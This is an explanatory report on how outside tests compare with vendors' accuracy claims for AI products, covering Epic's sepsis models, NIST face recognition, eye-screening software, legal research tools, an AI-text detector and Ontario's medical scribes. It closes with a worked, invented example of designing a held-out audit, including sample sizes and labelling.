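The researchers also complained of "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic answered that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and inputs, and that accuracy figures were on its customer website. Both statements can be true, because customers could read the documents but outsiders could not check them.

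Singh said Epic was not wrong in its analysis, and added, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." He still considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning. For a hospital that wants early warning, Singh has the stronger argument, because an alert that comes after the doctor already suspects sepsis is too late to be useful.

### Epic's other prediction tools

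Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 outside studies of Epic's tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and pooled the results for each tool into a weighted average.

| Tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC from outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
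| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Epic's figure was higher every time, but the gaps aren't directly comparable. Two of the three end-of-life studies tested the index only on cancer patients and found 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older and found 0.82, which is still below Epic's 0.89, but by about half as much as the pooled figure suggests. The sepsis average also comes from only three studies. Two are from Michigan and cover overlapping dates, so some patients are probably counted twice, and the third supplies the results for all nine other hospitals.

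Independent tests supported Epic's claim for the deterioration index, which predicts intensive care transfer or death. This may be partly because these events are easy to identify in hospital records, which leaves less room to dispute the labels. But missed appointments are just as easy to record, and the tool that predicts them still fell short of Epic's claim. Scores for the deterioration index also varied around the average, from 0.72 to 0.85 among seven hospitals in one study.

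Epic's claim about its index was accurate, but other scores performed better. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six warning scores on 362,926 encounters. A machine learning model called eCARTv5 had the highest AUROC, at 0.895. The National Early Warning Score, which uses no AI, came second at 0.831, ahead of Epic's index at about 0.80. Some of the researchers had ties to AgileMD, the company that sells eCARTv5.

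### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic began work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The company replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that broadly requires signs of organ dysfunction around the time doctors order cultures and antibiotics for a suspected infection. It also replaced the model's single weighted formula with a large set of small decision trees, which each hospital can retrain on its own records.

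Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic staff as the source of those figures. They tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, setting the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

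| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per patient | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC per prediction, next 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 was clearly better than version 1, which ran silently on the same patients and had an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Version 2 also depended less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Its AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. On this evidence, Epic's figures for version 2 were fair, and at two of the four hospital systems the model did better than Epic had claimed.

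Part of the rise at Michigan, from 0.63 in 2021 to 0.82, came from testing different patients. The 2021 study covered hospital admissions, while the new one included everyone evaluated in the emergency department. Many of those people go home within hours and are easy to rank as low risk. The median stay was about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, which had the highest figures. The comparison of the two versions on the same patients therefore measures the improvement better.

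Even when the model had a good AUROC, 74% to 87% of the patients who set off an alert did not have sepsis. A hospital also cannot safely borrow an alert threshold from another hospital's published results. Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory could set its at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases.

### Scoring patients or predictions

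A per-patient analysis gives each hospital stay one score, usually the highest before sepsis began. A per-prediction analysis judges every score by whether sepsis followed within a set time. At the four health systems, sepsis followed only 2% to 4% of high scores within four hours. A nurse who responded to every high score would have made 24 to 69 checks for each case found.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared per-patient and per-prediction evaluation on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. The study tested version 2 of the Epic model without local retraining, at a threshold of 25 that Epic recommended for a first evaluation. Staff did not see the scores. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. Positive predictive value was 14.5% per patient,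 or 6 false alerts for each true one, and 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

The per-patient method favours the tool. For a patient who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm, because they typically stayed less than five hours, compared with almost seven days for those with sepsis.

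Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after staff dismiss one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC per prediction dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They attribute the drop to early false alarms, which mute the tool during the hours when a later, correct alarm would have mattered.

The Tufts figure of 0.62 is much lower than the per-prediction figures from the other four systems. Tufts had not retrained the model, and it calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission before averaging, so the model gained no advantage from sepsis usually appearing early. The per-patient result matters more if a hospital uses the score for a watch list, and the per-prediction result matters more if it sends alerts to a nurse's screen.

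### How independent was the test of version 2?

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because its own studies found those scores unreliable. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan.

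The 60% sensitivity applies only to the cases left after the exclusion, which were 69.9% of the total at Michigan. If the excluded patients received no usable warning, the tool caught only about 42% of all cases there. The same calculation gives 51% in Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth.

Epic's rule is defensible. A patient who is already septic on arrival needs treatment more than a prediction, and an auditor should normally test a product as its instructions say to use it. The researchers also published the share excluded at each site, so readers can do the calculation above. But Epic had influenced a basic decision about which cases counted, so the sample was only partly independent, although the researchers ran the test, labelled the cases and scored the outputs independently. A second set of results that counted the excluded patients as missed would have dealt with most of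 this problem.

Local tuning also complicates independence. All four systems had retrained version 2 on their own past patients before using it, so the study did not measure how the product performs as Epic delivers it. The results at Tufts suggest that an untuned copy can also reach 0.86 per patient, though Tufts is only one hospital group. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for tuning, which a small hospital may take years to collect. A hospital that retrains a model also becomes one of its developers, so it has some stake in a good result when it tests the model.

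*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how Mass General Brigham, a group of nine Boston-area hospitals, limited that conflict. Epic set the model's structure and inputs, and the hospitals trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. They then ran it on 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024 that they had not used in training. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the alerts could not prompt the orders that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. In the study by Wong and colleagues the alerts were live, and their only evidence against this effect was that sepsis rates had stayed close to earlier levels.

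### What counts as sepsis

The outside tests of version 1 used a different definition of sepsis from Epic's, and their results disagreed with the company's. The results from the four health systems agreed with Epic's, but this may partly reflect a shared definition, since those tests used Sepsis-3, which Epic had used to train version 2. Dutta and colleagues examined this possibility by scoring the same predictions against three definitions.

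| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting to Medicare | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 depending only on how sepsis was defined, three times the width of the range Epic reported for version 2. The model did not score highest on the definition it was trained to predict, so testing a model on its training definition does not always raise the AUROC.

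The mix of patients affected the results even more. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.92 among those patients but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up most of the sepsis cases. The overall AUROC of 0.89 therefore overstates how well the tool works for these admitted patients.

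The study also found that the model's performance still depended partly on doctors' actions. Excluding scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3. But excluding scores recorded after the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75.

Many hospitals had not switched to the better version when these results appeared. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 organisations were running version 1 and 78 version 2 in May 2025. Wong and colleagues reported that by August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, but more than 100 still used version 1. A favourable test of "the Epic sepsis model" published in 2026 therefore did not apply to the version those hospitals used.

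## How have other products fared in outside tests?

Outsiders have tested face recognition software, eye-screening systems, legal research tools, a detector of AI-written text and medical note-takers. Some products matched their vendors' figures, and others fell well short. Most of these tests needed the vendors' cooperation, so the published results depend partly on which vendors agreed to take part.

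### Face recognition

NIST runs an ongoing test called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers send NIST compiled software that fits a standard interface, and NIST runs it on photographs they have never seen. In the identification part, the software searches a gallery of known faces for the person in a new photograph. According to NIST, the main collection holds 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, and smaller collections contain webcam images, side views and news photographs. NIST publishes the results under the developers' names. However, NIST (2020) acknowledges that one set of images came from the internet, where developers could have found it too.

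One of the best results came in a 2023 NIST test, when software from the French company IDEMIA correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a gallery of 12 million, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest round. The company reported more than 40% fewer errors in identifying visa photographs than its 2025 software had made, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). These figures come from NIST's tests, so a buyer can check the company's claim against what NIST published.

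A buyer still has to ask which category a vendor came first in. In the 2023 round, IDEMIA, CloudWalk, SenseTime and NEC each led at least one category, so all four could truthfully advertise a first place. NIST also publishes weak placings. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that Entrust's software ranked 178th on one comparison of visa and border photographs in January 2026, up from 289th.

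NIST's results apply to the software that developers submit, which may differ from what they sell, and to the kinds of photograph in its collections. Most of those photographs are fairly well-controlled portraits, so a police force searching with blurred street footage should expect more errors. NIST's 2019 report on how accuracy differs between demographic groups covered nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million images.

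### Eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. Health services regularly photograph patients' eyes, and software can identify from the photographs who needs an examination. These products did well in the trials that supported their clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026), sensitivity was 87.2% for LumineticsCore, the first to gain clearance, and 95.5% for Eyenuk's EyeArt.

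Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven products on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*. The images came from routine screening in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018, and nobody had used them to develop any of the products. They included poor-quality images, which the researchers kept in the test. Each company supplied its software on a computer that stayed offline during the test, and the researchers erased the computer afterwards. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the original grades from Veterans Affairs staff.

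These sensitivities come from a test that counted any retinopathy, or an unreadable image, as a reason to refer the patient. By the published counts, the software should have flagged 8,465 screening visits. The images were unreadable in 3,861 of them, and the disease was mild in another 3,321. Only 1,283, or 15%, involved moderate or worse disease, the threshold many health systems use for referral. A system designed for that threshold would show low sensitivity in this test even if it rarely missed a serious case. However, Lee and colleagues had told the companies the test's threshold in advance and offered them details of the images so that they could adjust their software.

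In a second analysis, specialists reread 735 of the visits without seeing the original grades. The Veterans Affairs staff had caught every readable case of moderate or worse disease. Three of the seven systems did about as well, but three others missed significantly more. The worst missed 25.6% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, while the staff missed none. The published percentages and statistical test imply that this system missed 11 of 43 cases, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely.

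Lee and colleagues had agreed not to disclose which company each result belonged to, so no vendor could be held accountable for its score and hospitals could not use the scores to choose a product. Eyenuk was the only participating company with an FDA-cleared product at the time, but readers cannot tell which of the seven results came from that product, EyeArt.

A newer test in England named the products and found fewer missed cases. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight systems on images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. The systems detected 95.8% to 99.5% of proliferative cases, compared with 96.4% for the human graders who did the first reading. The systems differed much more in false alarms. The best wrongly flagged 4.3% of patients with no visible retinopathy,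 and the worst 61.4%. Retinal Physician estimates that the best system would remove 77% of cases from the human graders' queue in England, and the worst 26%.

An outside test partly confirmed the accuracy claimed for EyeArt. In a US validation with 893 patients, it had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 85.3%. *Implementing and evaluating a fully functional AI-enabled model for chronic eye disease screening in a real clinical environment* gives figures of 95.7% and 54.0% for more than 30,000 patients in the English screening programme. The sensitivity was almost the same, but of every 1,000 people who did not need referral, EyeArt would have flagged 460 in England, compared with 147 in the US study. The two studies defined referable disease slightly differently, which may explain some of this gap. False alarms are also less of a burden if a human grader rereads every flagged image,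 as the English studies envisaged, than if each one sends a patient to a hospital.

Three systems now have FDA clearance. Singapore uses a different one, SELENA+, nationally, and Scotland adopted automated triage in 2011, but most established national screening programmes do not yet use such software widely.

### Legal research tools

Courts have penalised lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented. Such false output is called hallucination. Vendors of legal research tools offered retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy, in which the tool finds relevant legal documents and gives them to a language model to write from. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, promised that its product "does not make up facts".

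Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims on 202 questions: 80 were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 rested on a false premise. They registered the questions before running the test, so they could not later drop those that the tools answered well. They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, rescored 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

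LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on more than one in six. The AI tool in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw research service was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. The remaining answers were incomplete. All the tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 working without a legal database, so retrieval helped.

The Westlaw tool was missing from the first version of the study because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers instead tested the company's Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on practical guides. A spokesperson objected that this was "not its intended use" and that Westlaw's tool was the right one, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. Thomson Reuters then provided access. Westlaw's tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated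 nearly twice as often, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024).

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers actually ask, and that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw. Only the vendors know what customers typically ask, and the researchers, who had chosen difficult questions, did not present their figures as error rates for ordinary use.

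An easier mix of questions probably does not explain the whole gap, though. Leaving out incomplete answers raises Westlaw's accuracy only to 56% (42 of every 75), and hallucinations were also common on general research questions. Thomson Reuters said two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements, but its reply did not include the grading criteria or the questions, so outsiders cannot check the 90% figure.

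LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* made a narrower defence, that the company promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucination. It had also released a second version since the study. A link to a real case can still mislead, as when the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by a different judge. LexisNexis also used the study as advertising, because Lexis+ AI had been accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

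A difficult sample is a fair test of a claim that a product never makes things up, because a few counterexamples would disprove it, but it is a poor basis for predicting how often a law firm will see errors. The 2024 results are also out of date because they describe early products from the time of GPT-4.

A later test had better results. *VLAIR* (2025), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, used 200 questions written by law firms and not shared with vendors in advance. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers for accuracy, sources and presentation without knowing who had produced them. Three legal research products and ChatGPT scored 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT. The test did not include Westlaw or Lexis+ AI, so it does not show whether they have improved.

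### A detector of AI-written text

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that it said could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, challenged the claim in 2025. The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* traces the figure to the tool's underlying model, which students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and published for free. They had trained it on research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT.

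The students tested their model on texts they had not used for training and published the results. Workado quoted the score for academic writing but sold the tool mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday text. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Workado had never tested the product on the kinds of text its customers submitted.

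The FTC mixed up the last two figures in its April 2025 announcement, which said independent testing showed 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. The 53.2% figure is the sensitivity. Accuracy was up to 74.5%, which is still far below 98.3% but better than the coin toss to which the FTC compared the tool. If half the test texts were AI-written and both figures came from the same run, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human-written texts. Such a tool would miss a lot of AI writing but seldom flag human writing.

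The students were independent of Workado, but they were testing their own model, and the FTC relied on their results instead of running a new test. The case therefore shows that a vendor misused an existing figure, but it gives only a rough idea of how well the product worked.

Workado settled without formally admitting wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities*. The final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, bars the company from claiming that its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The order lasts 20 years and also requires the company to describe that evidence on its website, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025).

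### Medical note-takers

AI scribes listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and draft a note for the medical record. In 2024, the Canadian province of Ontario tested AI scribes before recommending 20 to doctors. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, designed the process with health bodies. Each product wrote notes on two simulated consultations.

Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, reviewed the results in May 2026. All 20 approved products had made an error of some kind, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

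Two conversations are far too few to estimate how often a product makes errors. All the products also processed the same two, so a single unusual drug name could have caused errors in many of them. But errors this widespread in such a small test should have led to a larger one before approval.

In Ontario's evaluation of AI healthcare tools, the accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a vendor's total score, while a presence in Ontario counted for up to 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. A product with no marks for accuracy could therefore still have scored 96 out of 100. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reported that the agency responsible also approved 11 vendors that had not supplied the outside reports or security certification it had asked for.

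Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had happened during testing and not "in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. These particular errors did happen in testing, but doctors could then buy the products that had made them. Crawford also said that doctors make the final decisions, but the auditor had found that nothing required them to confirm that they had checked a note, CP24 (2026) reported. Supply Ontario agreed or partly agreed to all five recommendations on procurement.

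Other tests of scribes have had better results. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes for Primary Care*, which compared six products in Canada, found good to excellent notes, although all of them needed checking for omissions. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology in an outpatient context* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same hospital appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes scored higher on thoroughness and organisation but slightly lower on accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83, so their higher total does not show that they did worse on the measure where a mistake could hurt a patient.

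### The tests compared

| Product and test | Claim | Test sample | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, NIST | IDEMIA: top results in NIST's test | NIST's own collection, 26.6 million portraits | Best system in 2023 matched 99.88% | IDEMIA advertises its placings |
| Seven eye-screening systems, US veterans, 2021 | Sensitivity of 87.2% and 95.5% in two clearance trials | Researchers' choice, 311,604 routine images | Sensitivity 51–86% | None by name, as results were anonymous |
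| EyeArt, English screening programme | Sensitivity 95.5%, specificity 85.3% | Over 30,000 consecutive patients | Sensitivity 95.7%, specificity 54.0% | – |
| Legal research tools, Stanford, 2024 | Citations "hallucination-free"; hallucinations avoided | Researchers' choice, 202 difficult questions | Hallucinations in 17–33% of answers | Questions untypical; newer version available |
| Workado's text detector, FTC, 2025 | 98.3% accuracy | Model developers' choice, large sets of text | At most 74.5% on non-academic text | Settled without admitting wrongdoing |
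| 20 medical scribes, Ontario, 2024 | Vendors sought approval for sale to doctors | Buyer's choice, two simulated consultations | Errors by all 20 | Minister: errors arose only in testing |

### Vendors that stay out

Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies to the test on veterans' images, and five took part (22%). Google, Microsoft and the maker of the first FDA-cleared product were among those that did not. The researchers offered anonymity to encourage participation and listed the low turnout as a limitation. In the English test, eight of the 25 invited systems took part (32%).

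Vals AI goes further and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Vals AI's *Industry Reports* describes its first legal test, in February 2025, which covered seven tasks and let vendors choose which to enter. Five vendors made 25 entries, counting each product once per task, and withdrew five. Three of the withdrawn entries belonged to LexisNexis, which pulled out after Vals AI had written the report. LexisNexis said the timing had not worked, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

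None of the three largest legal research platforms appears in Vals AI's second test, in October 2025. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not enter. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying that the test was not designed for enterprise tools, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI discloses that it has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested, which gives it some reason to keep vendors happy.

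When vendors can choose whether to enter a test and withdraw after seeing their results, the published average can exceed the market average. Suppose ten vendors sell systems with true sensitivities of 50%, 55%, 60% and so on up to 95%, an average of 72.5%. Each knows from private tests roughly how good its system is. If only the four best enter, the published average is 87.5%. If the weakest of those four sees its result and withdraws, the average rises to 90%. Every published score is correct, but their average is 17.5 points higher than the market's.

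Withdrawals matter less to a buyer considering one of the systems in the English test, because that system's score does not depend on who else entered. But they can still distort the score. If vendors withdraw after an unlucky result and stay in after a lucky one, the remaining scores will tend to be slightly too high, as they are when a developer publishes the best of several tries.

Vendors may also stay out for reasons unrelated to quality. A test takes staff time, and the task may not suit the product. A market leader has more to lose than to gain from a test, while a small company might win customers by doing well. The absent products could therefore be better than those tested. Volunteering also did not guarantee good results for the companies in the veterans' test. If vendors know their own weaknesses, the average is more likely to be too high than too low, but a study with 22% participation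 cannot establish the size of the error or even its direction.

If the terms of use allow it, an auditor can test a product without asking the vendor, as the Stanford researchers did with Lexis+ AI. A buyer can also make testing a condition of sale, as Ontario did. NIST depends on developers who volunteer their software, but by 2023 it had tested software from more than 100 of them, and companies such as Iris ID were still joining in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

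### Do failures get more attention?

Publication bias may have the opposite effect. Journals and newspapers are more interested in a study showing that a famous product falls short than in one showing that it works as advertised. Researchers and regulators also pick targets that look suspicious. The Stanford team chose legal tools partly because of their bold advertising, and the FTC investigates companies that it thinks have misled customers. A collection of such cases will contain more failures than a random selection of products would.

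*If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn*, written by doctors for Healthy Debate, notes that headlines about the Ontario audit focused on hallucinations. It argues that the more important finding was that the purchasing agency had relied on vendors' own information without checking it.

Selective participation makes the products in a study look better than the market as a whole, while publication bias affects which studies people hear about. These biases do not cancel out, so nobody can work out from these cases what share of vendors exaggerate. Publication bias is least likely to affect studies that commit in advance to reporting every participant's result. NIST's standing programme comes closest to this, and the English eye-screening test reported results for all eight systems that took part. Both found some excellent products and very large differences between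 vendors, so a good result for one product is weak evidence about its competitors.

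## How is a held-out test built, step by step?

In an invented example of a held-out test, a city receives 50,000 written reports a year from residents, about everything from potholes to gas leaks. It pays for a language-model system that reads each report on the vendor's servers and flags those describing an immediate danger, so that a dispatcher can respond within the hour. After two years of use, the city wants to check the vendor's claim that the system catches at least 80% of urgent reports.

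### Stating the claim

The vendor's sentence doesn't specify which reports count or who decides what is urgent. The city rewrites it to claim that, of all the reports residents submit in a year, in any language, the installed system flags at least 80% of those that trained dispatchers would judge to need a response within an hour.

Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators decide why they are testing before they choose what to measure. This city is deciding whether dispatchers can stop reading unflagged reports, so missed emergencies matter most. A city choosing between two vendors would need results for both systems on the same reports.

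Lin and colleagues propose writing an "evaluation contract" (not a legal agreement) before interpreting any data. It specifies the outcome measured, the number of opportunities for that outcome, the conditions of use and the standard of comparison, so readers can check whether these terms match the claim. For the city, the outcome is a flag on an urgent report, the opportunities are all the urgent reports in a year, the conditions are ordinary use, and the standard is the vendor's 80%.

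Lin and colleagues worry mainly about records that organisations keep for other purposes. The city has a file of 40 complaints about emergencies that the system missed. The file leaves out every miss that nobody complained about, and it doesn't show the total number of urgent reports. Forty misses would be a terrible result if there were 100 urgent reports, but an excellent one if there were 3,500.

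### Choosing the cases

The city's sampling frame is every report from the past twelve months, including duplicates, misspelt reports and those that contain little more than a photograph. The frame covers a full year because the mix of reports changes with the seasons.

The vendor's servers have already received all these reports, but the city can still use them as a held-out sample because each report was new to the system when it arrived, and the city recorded whether the system flagged it. The city scores those recorded flags instead of sending the reports through again, because the vendor has now had the text for up to a year. The city also has to check that the vendor did not update the system during those months, since the flags would then come from more than one version.

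A computer draws the sample at random, since a clerk asked to pick typical reports would probably avoid the confusing ones. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows how a selected sample can mislead. If two models each solve half of all tasks, a test made only of tasks that model A solves and model B fails scores A at 100% and B at 0%. The paper also criticises Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult public test, for keeping only questions that five models had failed, which disadvantages those five against any newer model. For the same reason, the city cannot build its sample from the complaints file.

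### How many cases?

The number of cases depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a rate such as sensitivity, the usual formula is

n = z²p(1−p)/d²

where n is the number of true cases needed, p is the expected rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It comes from solving the margin of error for a proportion, d = z√(p(1−p)/n), for n. The city expects a sensitivity of about 80% and wants to be within 5 percentage points:

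n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246

The city needs 246 urgent reports, but it doesn't know in advance which reports are urgent. If 7% are, it has to label 246 / 0.07, or about 3,500 reports, to find enough of them. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* credits Buderer with this version of the formula, which divides by how common the condition is. To plan for specificity, the auditor divides by the share of non-urgent reports instead.

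Medical researchers plan studies the same way. *What is the significance of a new breast mass in women* needed 73 women with cancer to measure a sensitivity of 95% to within 5 points. About 20% of referred women had cancer, so the study needed 365 women in total. *Neonatal sepsis* calculated that it needed 38 newborns with confirmed sepsis but recruited only 75 newborns in total, which is enough only if about half of them have it.

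Halving the city's margin of error to 2.5 points would quadruple the number of reports needed, to about 14,000. An auditor who has no idea what rate to expect can set p at 0.5, which gives the largest sample, 385 true cases for a 5-point margin.

The formula does not work for a system that makes no mistakes in the test, because p(1−p) is then zero. Statisticians instead use the rule of three, which gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n on the true failure rate after n trials without a failure. For 300 trials, that limit is 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9% chance of passing all 300, which is about the 5% that a 95% confidence level allows.

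*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns against treating zero observed events as proof of no risk. The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For example, if the city's sample contains 60 urgent reports of a gas smell and the system flags them all, it might still miss up to 5% of such reports.

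Subgroups may need extra cases. One report in ten is in Spanish, so a random draw of 3,500 would contain about 350 Spanish reports, of which only about 25 would be urgent. The margin of error for those 25 would be about 16 points. The city therefore samples each group separately (a stratified sample), taking 3,500 of the 45,000 English reports and 1,500 of the 5,000 Spanish ones. This over-represents Spanish reports, so when combining the results the city has to count each sampled English report as 45,000 / 3,500 = 12.9 reports and each Spanish one as 5,000 / 1,500 = 3.3.

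### Labelling the cases

Two dispatchers read each of the 5,000 reports separately, without seeing the system's flag or each other's answer. If they saw the flag, they might follow it in doubtful cases, and the labels would share the system's mistakes. At a minute per report, the two readings take about 167 hours. The dispatchers work from a written guide to recurring questions, such as whether a broken traffic light is urgent, and they first practise on 100 reports from outside the sample.

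The city publishes how often the two dispatchers agreed. Some agreement is expected by chance, since two people who each marked 7% of reports as urgent at random would agree on 87% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For 95% agreement, kappa is (95 − 87) / (100 − 87) = 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

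Even a low rate of labelling errors distorts the results a lot when true cases are rare. The English sample contains 245 urgent reports and 3,255 others. If the dispatchers wrongly mark just 1% of the others as urgent, they add 33 false cases. A system that catches 196 of the real 245 (80%) and correctly ignores the false ones will appear to catch 196 of 278, or 71%. A senior dispatcher therefore rereads every report that either reader marked urgent and a random batch of the rest, still without seeing the flags, and settles any disagreement.

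A language model could label the reports much more cheaply. The International Network's guidance recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily. In the city's case, the labelling model might misread the same reports as the model under test, and those errors would not show up in the results.

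### Setting the pass mark

Before anyone compares the labels with the flags, the city writes down how it will judge the result. The main measure is the weighted sensitivity at the alert threshold that dispatchers already use. An urgent report that the system failed to process counts as a miss, because no dispatcher received an alert. The city will also publish the share of flags that were correct and separate results for each language.

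The pass mark has to allow for chance, because a sample gives only an estimate. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the vendor's claim is true, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The auditor also sets a tolerance, the acceptable chance of rejecting a true presumption.

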